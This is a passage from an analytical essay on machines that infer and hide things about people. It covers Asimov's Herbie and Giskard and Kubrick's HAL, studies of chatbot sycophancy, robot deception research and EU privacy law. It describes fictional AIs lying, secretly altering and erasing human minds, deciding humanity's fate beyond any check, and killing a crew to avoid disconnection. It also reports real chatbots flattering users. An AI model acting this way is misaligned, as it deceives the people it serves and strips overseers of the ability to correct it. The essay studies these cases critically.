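SF Appreciation (2012) reads the dilemma somewhat differently, as a conflict between lies, which harm people by depriving them of the truth, and the truth, which sometimes hurts. On that reading, Herbie broke the First Law with his first lie, and it is hard to explain why he didn't break down sooner. Calvin's version fits the text better, because Herbie seems to count only the pain he can feel in the minds around him. He tells her that he can't understand everything in those minds.

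Asimov Reviews asks whether a robot without telepathy would have behaved the same way if Calvin had told it that she was in love with Ashe. Asimov comes close to answering this in "Satisfaction Guaranteed" (1951). Tony, a household robot who cannot read minds, works out from ordinary evidence that the woman he serves thinks very little of herself. He pretends to be her lover and lets the neighbours see them kiss, and she falls in love with him. A robot can get into the same kind of trouble as Herbie if it can make a decent guess about someone's feelings and has a duty to spare them.

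Real chatbots also tell people what they want to hear. Cheng (2025) compared 11 language models with human judges and found that the models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more than people did, even when the users mentioned manipulating others. Stanford (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which people who got agreeable advice became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, but still preferred the agreeable chatbot.

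If a company trains a chatbot on the answers people like best, and people like agreement, it will learn to agree. It doesn't need a First Law to do this, or to infer much about the particular user, since most people who describe a quarrel would like to hear that they were in the right. The outcome is similar to Herbie's behavior, but the cause is different.

### Giskard's secret

Giskard belongs to Han Fastolfe, a roboticist on the planet Aurora. As a child, Fastolfe's daughter Vasilia experimented on Giskard and unknowingly gave him the ability to read and adjust the minds of people and robots. Fandom's *R. Giskard Reventlov*, an entry in a reader-written encyclopedia, says he used this ability in keeping with the Laws of Robotics, including to stop anyone from discovering it. Robot ethicists would call this hidden-state deception, because he conceals a capacity he has.

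In *The Robots of Dawn*, the detective Elijah Baley travels from Earth to find out who destroyed the mind of Jander, a robot that looks human. Kelden Amadiro had been secretly questioning Jander to learn how to build such robots, because he wanted the planet Aurora to use them to settle the galaxy without Earth. The robot Giskard shut Jander down to stop him. According to the TV Tropes page on the novel, Giskard also nudged Amadiro's political rival Fastolfe, as well as the head of Aurora's legislature and Jander's last owner, into letting Baley take the case. Giskard wanted to see whether people from Earth were fit to settle the galaxy.

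Baley works out that Giskard can read minds by watching what he does. Fandom reports that Giskard had often acted as though he knew what others were thinking. For example, when Baley had a panic attack on the ship to Aurora, Giskard came to his rescue from outside the room, although another robot, Daneel, was already inside. Suppose Baley had thought the odds that any robot could read minds were 1 to 10,000, and that each incident like this was 50 times as likely if Giskard could. Three independent incidents would multiply the odds by 125,000, to 12.5 to 1, a probability of 0.93. Giskard can avoid talking about his ability, but he can't help people in time without showing that he knew they needed help.

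When Baley confronts him, Giskard admits it. He then puts a block in Baley's mind, so that Baley still knows the secret but can't tell anyone.

The plot gives Giskard several reasons for secrecy. His influence works only on people who don't suspect it, because politicians who knew about him would wonder which of their decisions were their own. Someone who knew about his telepathy could also try to copy it by questioning him, just as Amadiro had hoped to learn how to build humanlike robots by questioning one. And people would be frightened. Herbie's makers kept him secret even from most of their own staff because they feared how opponents of robots would react to a mind-reading machine. These are respectable reasons, and the risk of copying might persuade even someone who hated the idea of Giskard. But they all also protect his power, and he alone decides whether they are good enough.

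Giskard's influence is harder to detect than Herbie's lies. Herbie makes false statements, which his listeners can compare with other evidence. Bogert repeats one to Lanning, Ashe mentions his wedding to Calvin, and the lies are exposed within days. Giskard changes people's judgement without making any statement they could check, and if necessary he removes their memory of what happened. Calvin can call Herbie a liar, but Fastolfe has nothing to complain about because the decision Giskard influenced feels like his own.

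### A benevolent machine that nobody can check

Two centuries later, in *Robots and Empire*, Baley is dead and only Daneel knows what Giskard can do. Amadiro and a younger roboticist, Levular Mandamus, are planning to destroy the Earth's population with a device that speeds up natural radioactivity in the planet's crust. The First Law prevents Daneel and Giskard from attacking the two men, so they work out the Zeroth Law, which forbids a robot to injure humanity or, through inaction, to allow humanity to come to harm. It lets them harm a person if that protects everyone else.

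Vasilia works out that Giskard is telepathic, and he makes her forget. He then alters Amadiro's brain and wipes his memory of the plan. Mandamus claims that he only wanted the radioactivity to build up over many decades. Giskard comes to believe that humanity would be better off if it had to leave the Earth, so he lets Mandamus go ahead and wipes Mandamus's memory too. The strain of having broken the First Law for an uncertain benefit destroys Giskard's brain, but he first passes his telepathy on to Daneel.

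Nobody asks the people of Earth whether they want to leave. In Asimov's later history Giskard's forecast comes true, and the settlers go on to found a galactic empire. This is weak evidence that the decision was sound, because Asimov was linking two series of novels, one of which already contained a radioactive Earth and a galactic empire, so the forecast had to come true. A real machine in Giskard's position would have no such guarantee.

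The reviewer David Langford complained in the magazine *White Dwarf* that the Zeroth Law amounts to the end justifying the means, and that Asimov did not seem even mildly worried about it. That is a little unfair, because Giskard, the robot who acts on the law, is killed by his doubt about the end. But such doubt is nearly useless as a safeguard, because it stops Giskard only after he has decided the fate of a planet. No one was in a position to stop him earlier, because he had silenced Baley and made Vasilia forget, and Daneel had helped to develop the law he was applying.

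In *Opaque Benevolence*, Dongre applies the Zeroth Law to AI assistants. Dongre objects that hidden instructions determine what these assistants may say and refuse, and that users must trust the rules to serve the public good without being able to inspect or contest them. The comparison holds for users, who see only the assistant's behaviour. It does not hold for the company, because people there wrote the instructions and can read and change them, whereas nobody in the novels wrote Giskard's plan.

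### HAL asks a personal question

In *2001*, HAL runs a spaceship carrying five astronauts to Jupiter, three of them in hibernation. In a television interview early in the voyage, quoted in Modemac's *Part 4*, he claims that no computer of his series has ever "made a mistake or distorted information". The interviewer also asks whether HAL has emotions. According to Washington State University's *2001*, a scene-by-scene summary, an astronaut replies, in effect, that HAL behaves as if he does because his designers wanted him to seem human.

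HAL beats one of the waking astronauts, Frank Poole, at chess and praises the sketches of the other, David Bowman. He then asks Bowman whether he is having second thoughts about the mission. He mentions the strange stories about something found on the Moon, the secrecy of the preparations, and the drama of bringing three of the crew aboard already in hibernation. Instead of answering, Bowman says that HAL must be working on his psychology report about the crew. Kinolab's *Dave's Evaluation* describes the clip in which HAL admits this. Shmoop's *Scene 18 Summary* recounts that HAL then suddenly reports that a part of the ship's antenna will fail within 72 hours.

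HAL's question is a probing action, but it reveals little because Bowman, like the language models in safety tests, infers that he is being evaluated and says so instead of saying what he thinks.

HAL's own state is just as hard to infer from the scene. He may be doing a routine assessment, or checking how much Bowman has guessed. Some viewers think he is hinting, so that Bowman will discover what HAL is not allowed to tell him. Most first-time viewers will think only of the routine assessment, because they don't yet know that HAL has anything to hide.

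Near the end, as Bowman shuts HAL down, a screen plays a recorded briefing by Heywood Floyd, an official who helped to plan the mission. According to the transcript in IMDb's *2001*, Floyd explains that the first evidence of intelligent life beyond the Earth has been found on the Moon, and that only HAL has known this on board during the voyage. So HAL knew the truth behind the rumours when he asked Bowman about them. He also talked as if they puzzled him too, which goes further than withholding information and makes his boast about never distorting it hard to believe.

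Between these two scenes, the antenna part turns out to be working perfectly, so HAL's prediction that it would fail looks like a mistake. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a small pod, check that HAL can't hear them, and agree to disconnect him if he is wrong. HAL watches their mouths through the pod's window. He kills Poole and the three sleeping astronauts, and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. He then explains how he knew about the plan, telling Bowman in the dialogue posted by the University of Illinois that despite their precautions "I could see your lips move".

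The two men had kept HAL from hearing them but forgotten that he could see them. People make the same kind of mistake when they delete their names from an online comment but leave in a mention of the hook turn. The men had agreed to disconnect HAL if he was wrong, but he tells Bowman that they were planning to disconnect him, without mentioning the condition. The film leaves unclear whether he thought the condition made no difference because he already knew he was malfunctioning, or simply ignored it.

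### Why did HAL kill the crew?

Kubrick deliberately left HAL unexplained in the film. *What was HAL?* (Abrams, 2017) draws on the director's archive to show that he cut the narration and most of the explanatory scenes from the script. He told an interviewer that he didn't want to give viewers a "verbal road map". In private, he had clearer ideas about HAL. A 1966 draft describes HAL as a conscious being who can feel pain and pleasure, and in a letter about IBM, which was advising the production, Kubrick wrote that a main theme of the story was "a psychotic computer".

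An earlier draft of the script also had a character who could have explained HAL to the audience. In the draft quoted in Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick*, a second HAL tells Bowman that he is doing the right thing, because the first has become "dangerously unreliable". The Register's *2001* (2018) calls this second computer benevolent and determined to thwart its twin. The film drops this character, so nobody on the ship can say what is happening inside HAL, and viewers have to infer it from what he does.

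Arthur C. Clarke, who developed the story with Kubrick, wrote the novel at the same time and explained much more in it than the film does. HAL's basic programming required him not to conceal information from the crew, but his orders required him to conceal the purpose of the mission. According to TV Tropes, HAL was looking for a way to resolve this conflict without hurting anyone when he overheard Mission Control's plans to disconnect him temporarily. He had no concept of sleep, thought that disconnection would kill him, and panicked.

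HAL's reasoning is colder in the sequel, *2010*, which Clarke published in 1982 and Peter Hyams filmed in 1984. According to LIMSWiki's *HAL (robot)*, he had to report everything truthfully to the crew and also keep the secret from them. He could obey both instructions if the crew were dead, because there would be nobody left to keep the secret from.

HAL's dilemma has a way out, unlike the one Calvin puts to Herbie. Herbie finds that every option breaks his law, and he collapses. HAL finds an option that satisfies both his instructions to the letter, because neither requires him to keep the crew alive. The company loses a robot when Herbie breaks down, but four people die as a result of HAL's solution. A designer choosing between them would prefer a machine that stops when its instructions conflict, unless people depend on it for life support.

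Later in *2010*, HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, has to leave him behind to be destroyed so that the humans can escape. Chandra explains the danger to him, and HAL cooperates. Clarke evidently thought secrecy had made HAL dangerous and honesty could make him safe again.

The Register's article points out that the novel and the film ended up as different versions of the story, so Clarke's explanation is good evidence of what Clarke had in mind but weaker evidence about Kubrick's HAL. The writer Harlan Ellison thought at the time that the aliens might have sabotaged the computer. Centauri Dreams' *The People's Space Odyssey* (2020) still lists HAL's reasons among the mysteries that the film left to its audience. Several hidden states could explain HAL's behaviour, as with the student who walked round the building, but in HAL's case nobody can check which is correct.

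### Whose secret was it?

| | Herbie | Giskard | HAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he hides | The truth about other people's thoughts, and what he knows about his own brain | That he can read and adjust minds | The purpose of the mission, and that he read the men's lips |
| Who imposed the secrecy | Nobody ordered it; it follows from the First Law and his idea of harm | Giskard himself | The mission's planners, but nobody told him to hide the lip-reading |
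| Whom it served | His listeners, for a few days | Humanity, in his judgement, and his own power | The planners' security, then HAL |
| How it came out | Two people compared his answers, and Ashe mentioned his wedding | Baley and Vasilia deduced it from the evidence | A recording played, and HAL told Bowman about the lips |

Of the three, only HAL keeps a secret because people told him to, and his is the case a designer could most easily prevent. Herbie's makers did not choose to build a robot that lies, but the planners of the Jupiter mission chose to make HAL hide something from a crew he was supposed to be open with. On Clarke's account, that choice led to everything that followed.

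HAL's lip-reading fits that explanation less well. Nobody had ordered him to spy on the two men or to hide what he saw, and by then he was concealing things for his own purposes. The film leaves open whether the authorised concealment led to this one, but the order of events makes it at least plausible that a machine with one authorised secret would find it easier to keep another.

### What stories can and can't show

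AI researchers have taken these stories seriously, mostly as sources of questions. MIT's *Turing Option* records that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wanted to show Asimov draft chapters of his own novel because they dealt with a problem Asimov had explored, how to keep a robot or a person from going insane. Ron Brachman, an AI expert at AT&T, asked whether HAL has the emotions he appears to display and whether any machine could care about humans. He said that he and his colleagues loved to speculate about this but had no proofs, in remarks quoted in Shmoop's *HAL (Douglas Rain)*.

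One objection to such stories is that they mislead people about real machines. Herbie hears thoughts, HAL reads lips without missing a word, and neither has to rely on uncertain estimates. Real systems mistake women for men and adults for teenagers. Someone who learnt about these machines from Asimov might worry a great deal about a computer that knows too much and hardly at all about one that is confidently wrong, although confident error is the more common problem in most of the real cases.

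The objection is right that real machines lack this accuracy, so fiction is a poor guide to what they can do. But perfect insight also makes the stories useful as thought experiments. When a search company considers whether to warn someone about cancer, the argument soon turns to false alarms. Herbie raises no false alarms, so the only question left is what he should do with what he knows, and his dilemma shows that better accuracy would not settle whether to tell people what a machine has inferred.

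Giving these machines human motives is harder to defend. HAL pleads for his life while Bowman disconnects him, and USC's *2001* argues that human and computer trade places in this scene, since Bowman works almost silently, as HAL did while watching the crew die. The scene encourages the audience to look for fear or malice in a machine that hides something, but training alone was enough to make the chatbot deny knowing its user's gender.

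Still, Calvin's argument works against any machine that follows those six premises, whether or not it can suffer. Clarke's explanation doesn't require HAL to panic, because two orders can contradict each other in a machine that feels nothing. A story can show that a set of rules can have results its designer didn't intend, but not how likely those results are, because the author picks the case and decides how it ends.

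Writers also have to reveal the secret to the reader. Herbie contradicts himself in front of witnesses, Baley is a brilliant detective, and Floyd's recording starts to play at just the right moment. A machine that was never found out would leave the writer without a plot, so anyone who judges from fiction will probably expect such machines to get caught more often than they really would.

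## Whether a machine should say what it has inferred

A child takes two cardboard superheroes, Red Octopus and Dragon Lady, from a box and hides them in a treasure chest. The adult in the room turns her back, saying she wants to be surprised later. A few minutes later, the child is holding the closed chest and chatting to a robot called Jimmy, which says it would tell a story about Red Octopus and Dragon Lady, "just like you did".

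Leite and Lehman (2016), in *The Robot Who Knew Too Much*, staged this scene to test whether children notice when a robot knows something it shouldn't, and whether they mind. The characters carried hidden radio tags, and an antenna under the table detected which tags were still in the box, so Jimmy's software could infer that the two missing ones were in the chest. Like Herbie, Jimmy was never wrong, so the children can't have been reacting to a mistake.

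### How the children reacted

Twenty-eight children aged 4 to 10 took part, 14 in each of two groups. Every child had already told a story about two other characters, Whirlwind and Hot Dog Guy, and Jimmy began by asking about it. With one group, Jimmy then told its own story about the two characters the child had just mentioned. With the other group, it told a story about the characters in the chest. Two hidden operators ran the robot, one moving its body and the other choosing its lines from a script.

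Most of the children came with a parent. Twenty-five of these parents, who did not know what the study was about, rated their child's reaction when Jimmy's story began, from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).

| | Characters the child had mentioned | Characters hidden in the chest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 4 to 6 | 3.88 | 3.80 |
| Aged 7 to 10 | 4.60 | 3.29 |
| Girls | 4.38 | 3.14 |
| Boys | 3.80 | 4.00 |

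The older children and the girls reacted less happily to the hidden characters, though their averages were still slightly above the middle of the scale. Leite and Lehman could not tell whether age or gender mattered, because the adults' ratings of the second group covered only one older boy and one younger girl.

The younger children noticed too, and most of those who heard about the hidden characters looked straight at the chest to make sure it was closed. They also looked away from the robot and the adults more often than the other group did. Leite and Lehman suggest that some may have felt they had done something wrong, such as opening the chest by accident. Jimmy had not told them how it knew about the characters, and a child who can't see how a robot found something out may well blame herself. The study did not include a version in which Jimmy explained the tags.

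All the children told Jimmy that the story was good. On paper afterwards, the group that had heard about the hidden characters rated it a worse storyteller than the other group did (about 4.3 out of 5, against 4.9). They also liked it slightly less (4.3 against 4.7), but this difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in how many wanted to play with it again. With 14 children in a group, the lack of significant differences is weak evidence that the revelation did no lasting harm. There was also only one revelation, and it was about something trivial because the researchers had avoided personal information.

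### A robot that glances at the answer

A machine can also reveal information without saying anything. In *Nonverbal Leakage in Robots*, Mutlu, Yamaoka and colleagues (2009) had 26 Japanese students play a guessing game against a robot. The robot picked one of fourteen objects on a table, and the student asked yes-or-no questions until they identified it. Just before answering, human players in an earlier session had often glanced at the object they had picked. The researchers had the robots do the same in half of the rounds, with two glances of 400 milliseconds each.

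Students needed fewer questions and less time when the robot glanced. A random draw assigned each student to either Geminoid, an android that looks almost human, or Robovie, which has a stylised face. When the two groups were analysed separately, the gain in speed was significant only for Geminoid, and barely so. The two robots may still have had similar effects, since a small experiment can easily detect an effect in one group and miss a similar one in the other. In a follow-up with twelve people, observers correctly named the object a robot was looking at 32 per cent of the time for Robovie and 40 per cent for Geminoid, compared with 7 per cent expected by chance.

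Students who said they had noticed the glances did no better than those who said they hadn't. Mutlu and colleagues take this as a sign that people read such cues unconsciously. If so, people could learn something from a robot's glances without realizing that the robot had told them anything.

Jimmy revealed a fact about the child, while these robots revealed their own choices. But a robot could give away what it has inferred about a person in the same way, for example by glancing at their medicine cabinet when they ask what to pack. People glance like this unintentionally, whereas a robot does it because someone programmed the glance or failed to prevent it. The same programmer could make the robot look at the wrong object on purpose.

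### Three ways for a robot to deceive

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher (2020) divides robotic deception into three types by what the misleading signal is about. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell a treatment. In superficial state deception, a robot suggests that it has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, such as affection. In hidden state deception, a robot conceals a capacity or inner state that it does have. Danaher's example, taken from earlier work on robots and privacy, is a robot that turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording.

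He argues that hidden state deception is the most serious of the three, in roughly these steps:

1. A robot that lies about the outside world does the same wrong as a person who tells the same lie, so it raises no special problem.
2. We can only judge anyone's feelings from how they behave. If a robot behaves in every respect and over time as if it cared, we have as much reason to believe it as we would a person, so its show of affection is not deceptive merely because it is a robot.
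3. Friends and relatives have what the philosopher Avishai Margalit calls thick relations, built on shared history and a sense of belonging. These carry duties of loyalty that a shop does not owe its customers.
4. Companies sell some robots as companions, and people share their lives with them, so those relations can be thick too.
5. A companion that hides what it is doing, against its user's interests, gives the user reason to rethink the whole relation. Danaher calls this betrayal, and thinks it calls for stricter rules than ordinary deception does.

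Many readers will not accept the second step. Danaher admits the irony that a robot can betray someone only if its friendship could have been real. Someone who thinks robot friendship is always an illusion can still object to the hidden camera, because a company used the illusion to get into a person's home. Danaher allows for this objection by asking whose purposes a robot's signals serve, and very often they will serve the manufacturer's.

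The ranking is also open to doubt. A false diagnosis can do far more damage than an unnecessary video of someone hoovering, and Danaher accepts that constant bad advice could undermine a thick relation too. His claim is best read as describing a particular kind of wrong, in addition to any other harm the deception does.

People's reactions fit his ranking reasonably well. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes a study by Andres Rosero and colleagues in which 498 people each read about one deceptive robot. In the medical story, a robot told a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband would be home soon. In the shop story, a robot complained of pain it couldn't feel. In the third story, a cleaning robot filmed a visitor without her knowledge. Participants disapproved most of the cleaning robot and least of the lie to the patient. But each type of deception appeared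 in only one story, and a kind lie to a grieving woman is easy to forgive. Participants would probably have disapproved more of a medical robot that lied for money.

### Is silence deception?

A machine's inference about a person is one of its internal states, so hiding it may count as hidden state deception. However, Danaher's definition requires the robot to send a misleading signal, through something it says, shows or does, that violates people's expectations of such signals and serves some further purpose. A search engine that infers a user may have cancer but keeps returning ordinary results does not deceive anyone by this definition, because it has sent no misleading signal.

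A system can easily go from withholding an inference to misleading people about it. A shop misleads its customers if it prints lawn mowers beside nappies to make its baby offers look random, as Target reportedly did. An assistant misleads a user if it has concluded that he is about to lose his job but asks "Is anything worrying you?" as if it had no idea. And a chatbot lies if someone asks what it has worked out about them and it replies that it doesn't make such guesses.

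In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) consider deception from the perspective of the person deceived. They argue that a robot can create false beliefs without anyone intending it, and that this is wrong when it harms individuals or society. On their account, a silent machine can deceive if its appearance leads people to underestimate what it can detect, as a teddy bear with a microphone might.

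The robot Jimmy is an awkward case for both accounts. The children believed their choice was private mainly because the experimenter turned her back. If Jimmy had kept quiet, it would have sent no false signal, but the children would have gone home with a false belief that an adult had given them. When Jimmy told its story, it ended the deception and made some of the children uncomfortable.

Danaher's idea of betrayal covers cases that his definition of deception does not. If a companion robot inferred that its owner was lonely and quietly told a company that sells subscriptions to lonely people, she would have good reason to rethink her relationship with the robot, even if it had never misled her. The robot's silence is wrong here because it uses the inference against her. If it instead told no one what it had inferred and suggested that she ring her sister, few people would call its silence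 betrayal.

### Five things a designer can do

Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, imagine a user who notices that her assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and shorter walks. It has inferred a chronic illness from a symptom she once mentioned in passing. A designer could have handled that inference in five ways:

| Option | What the assistant does | What the user can find out | Main drawback |
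|---|---|---|---|
| Never compute it | Suggests ordinary recipes | There is nothing to find out | No help if she is ill and would have wanted it |
| Compute and discard | Adjusts one meal plan, then deletes the estimate | Very little | She can't correct a mistake, and the assistant may repeat it |
| Ask | Asks whether she wants less salt | That salt seemed relevant | Interrupts, and may hint at the suspicion |
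| Show it for correction | Lists the suspected illness and the message it came from | The conclusion and the evidence | Anyone else who can open the account can read it |
| Act silently | Keeps suggesting low-salt recipes | Whatever she can guess from the recipes | A mistake can last for years |

Whether a system should make an inference depends on the task. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2026) argues that inference isn't a privacy violation by itself, since personalisation depends on it. It becomes a privacy problem when a system derives sensitive knowledge beyond what the task needs or what the person would reasonably expect, particularly if the system keeps that knowledge and uses it elsewhere. A travel assistant needs to know where someone is going and what they like, but it doesn't need to go through their medical history.

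Discarding the estimate prevents a different problem, in which individually harmless pieces of information become revealing when combined. Salha-Galvan and Xu give the example of a calendar entry, an earlier conversation and a few later recommendations that together reveal medical treatment. Outsiders can't see whether a system has deleted an estimate, so Salha-Galvan and Xu want auditors to examine what the system retrieves, keeps and passes on to other programs, as well as its final response to the user.

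Questions work best when they are about the need and leave out the supposed cause. An assistant choosing a recipe can learn all it needs by asking "Would you like less salt?" If it asks "Do you have heart disease?", it is requesting much more information and could frighten someone who doesn't have the condition.

A designer who thinks only about the recipes will end up preferring silence. Suppose low-salt recipes are worth 5 points to someone who needs them and cost 3 points to someone who doesn't, and a question costs 1 point in annoyance. If p is the probability that she needs them, then on average:

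- acting silently is worth 5p − 3(1 − p)
- asking first is worth 5p − 1
- doing nothing is worth 0

The assistant should do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and about 0.67, and switch the recipes without telling her when p is higher. By this calculation, the more confident a machine is about someone's health, the less reason it has to mention it. But the calculation leaves out what she loses by not knowing that the assistant has drawn a conclusion about her. If that loss is more than 1 point, asking is better than silent action at every value of p. Nobody has measured the loss, and it surely varies between people, but a designer who leaves it out is in effect treating it as zero.

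### What users say they accept

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a language model could infer from their own chat histories. Their tool, the Reflective Layer, extracts facts that people stated, then draws conclusions from them and links each conclusion to the messages behind it. Each participant chose six conclusions about themselves to rate, and the tool added the most sensitive of those they had passed over. Participants rated twelve conclusions each, except for one who rated eleven, for a total of 215.

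The 18 participants were more interested than upset when they saw what had been inferred about them, averaging 4.33 out of 5 for "interested" and 1.67 for "upset". Their average comfort with individual inferences was 3.97, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when those inferences also surprised them. Comfort averaged 1.74 for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, and 3.17 for the 12 they found intrusive but expected. Most participants worried about how the system could have known, as the children with the treasure chest may have done. One woman, on reading that she might be socially isolated, said "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected anyone to draw it from what she had typed.

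Of the inferences that made participants uncomfortable, 22 were inaccurate and 15 were accurate. Many of the errors came from treating the content of a task as information about the person who requested it. The tool recorded details from a job advert that one participant had pasted in as facts about that person, and it concluded from a brainstorm for a business course that another was interested in acting.

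Comfort also depended on who would use the inference and for what:

| Type of inference | ChatGPT's provider, to improve conversations | Advertisers, to choose adverts | Outside tools, to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

Even the nine people most concerned about privacy averaged 3.56 for the provider. Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with that company and got something in return. Each question paired one recipient with one purpose, so the study doesn't show how they would feel if the provider itself used an inference to sell adverts, which is a realistic possibility.

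Participants wanted to correct or withdraw wrong inferences, and to stop accurate but private ones from being shared further. They thought some inferences should expire when the task that produced them ended, and several wanted the company to ask every time before it shared anything. Monteiro and colleagues recommend offering these controls separately instead of as a single switch, but they recognise that constant requests for permission would wear people out.

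The figures come from 18 people, most of them young and very used to AI, who agreed to give a research tool their chat history, so they were probably more relaxed about privacy than the general public. But half of the inferences they saw were chosen because they looked sensitive, and a more ordinary selection might have bothered people less. The tool also showed what a model could infer, which may differ from what ChatGPT stores.

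### A mirror that nobody has built

The user with the low-sodium recipes comes from a proposal for an application called Latent Mirror, which goes further than the Reflective Layer because it is meant to show which inference is affecting the assistant's answers. If she asked why the assistant keeps suggesting those recipes, Latent Mirror would look for features in the model's activations linked to the pattern, offer an interpretation such as "inferred chronic health condition", and quote the message that prompted the inference. She could then suppress the feature and see whether the recipes change. The dashboard that Chen and colleagues built did something similar for age, gender, education and wealth.

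That last step is the best part of the idea because it lets her check the explanation without having to trust the application. If the recipes stay the same with the feature suppressed, the explanation is probably wrong. If they change, the feature matters, but it might represent something milder, such as an interest in healthy food.

Huang and colleagues present Latent Mirror as speculative and acknowledge the obstacles. Methods that translate activations into words can produce descriptions that the model's computation doesn't support. Steering a model along one direction can change unrelated behaviour. A system with these faults could wrongly inform a healthy woman that her assistant had inferred she was ill. It would also put inferences that had existed only as patterns of numbers into plain words that an advertiser or a suspicious husband could read. Huang and colleagues mention targeted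 advertising among the risks.

### When telling someone does harm

Herbie lied because the truth hurt, and the truth can hurt. Two of Monteiro's participants found inferences uncomfortable, though neither said the system had got anything wrong. One read a flattering inference about how she had persevered while caring for someone and taking demanding courses, and it brought back a hard time she had not expected to think about. The other was uneasy about an inference from legal records that concerned gender identity, because of the political climate.

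A machine that says what it has inferred may also reveal it to other people in the room. Jimmy named the contents of the chest in front of the child's parent and the experimenter, which did no harm because the chest held only cardboard superheroes. Salha-Galvan and Xu describe an assistant that mentions a sensitive medical appointment when someone asks, "What should I do this morning?" On a phone, this might be exactly what the person needs, but the whole household would hear it from a loudspeaker in a shared kitchen. Staying silent doesn't fully prevent such disclosures, since a feed full of one party's videos shows a user's politics to anyone looking over her shoulder.

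These are good arguments against announcing inferences, but a machine can instead keep them on a page that the person opens when she chooses, behind a second password if they are sensitive, and say aloud only that there is something in her calendar. It could also let people decide in advance which subjects they never want to hear about. These measures won't help someone whose partner knows all her passwords. She would be safer if the system never made the inference.

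Designers should be more reluctant to act on an inference that they consider too upsetting to show. If a company would be embarrassed to tell a customer that it thinks she is lonely, it should question whether to choose her adverts on that basis. Safety is the main exception. A service may have to protect a child before it can discuss the matter with her, and it may have to withhold some of its evidence because she could use it to get round the protection. ChatGPT notifies adults when its age prediction has moved them to the teen version, but it does not list the signals that led to the move.

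### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which can include a guess about someone, even a wrong one. People can ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data, have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data erased. These rights are hard to apply to inferences. If a company records a 0.7 probability that a healthy man has diabetes, he can show that he doesn't have it, but the company may reply that 0.7 was a correct estimate given what it knew.

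The GDPR protects some kinds of personal data more strictly, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. In case C-184/20, the EU Court of Justice ruled in August 2022 on a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which officials' declarations of interests were published online. The declarations could name a spouse or partner, and a reader could infer the official's sexual orientation from the name. The court held that publishing data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact counts as processing sensitive data.

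It is hard to say which data should count as sensitive because of what can be inferred from it. A language model can draw some conclusion about health or religion from almost any long message history. Treating every such history as sensitive data would apply the strict rules to nearly everything people write. But if the rules apply only once somebody draws the conclusion, a company can store the messages without following them and make the inference later.

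Wachter and Mittelstadt, technology law scholars at Oxford, argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects people much better against the collection of data than against what others infer from it. They proposed that anyone drawing high-risk inferences, such as those that damage a reputation or are hard to verify, should first have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant to the decision, and that the method is statistically reliable. The person concerned could then challenge the result. This would address the case of the man with the 0.7 estimate, because the company would have to defend the estimate as well as report it. It remains a proposal, although parts of it resemble existing duties.

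Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data such as faces, voices and typing rhythm, so it doesn't apply to software that judges a worker's mood from the wording of her emails. In other settings, the Act requires anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it, and it set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this duty.

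The Act requires a shop to tell its customers that the system is running, but not what the system has inferred about them. A woman who walks past the sign may never learn that the system has labelled her as angry.

### Does a scowl mean anger?

The label may well be wrong. Barrett and colleagues, who began with different views of emotion, reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that they frequently express anger in other ways and also scowl when they are not angry, for example when concentrating. How people express an emotion also varies with the situation and the culture.

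Suppose people scowl 30 per cent of the time when they are angry and 10 per cent of the time when they aren't, and that one customer in ten is angry. Among 1,000 customers, 30 angry ones and 90 others will be scowling. A camera that labels every scowl as anger will be wrong three times out of four, even if it detects scowls perfectly. It will also miss 70 of the 100 angry customers.

Later work has found more regularity than this might suggest. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries, and found that particular expressions tended to appear in similar situations across most of the world. But the study linked faces to situations, not to what people said they felt. Someone smiling at a wedding may be happy, or may wish they were at home. Taking account of the situation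 should improve a machine's guess about what someone feels, as the base rate does, but it doesn't give the machine access to the feeling.

A machine that does speak up could therefore mention only what it has seen. For example, it could say, "You're frowning. Shall I explain that again?" The observation is true whether the person is angry, puzzled or short-sighted, and they can say which when they answer.
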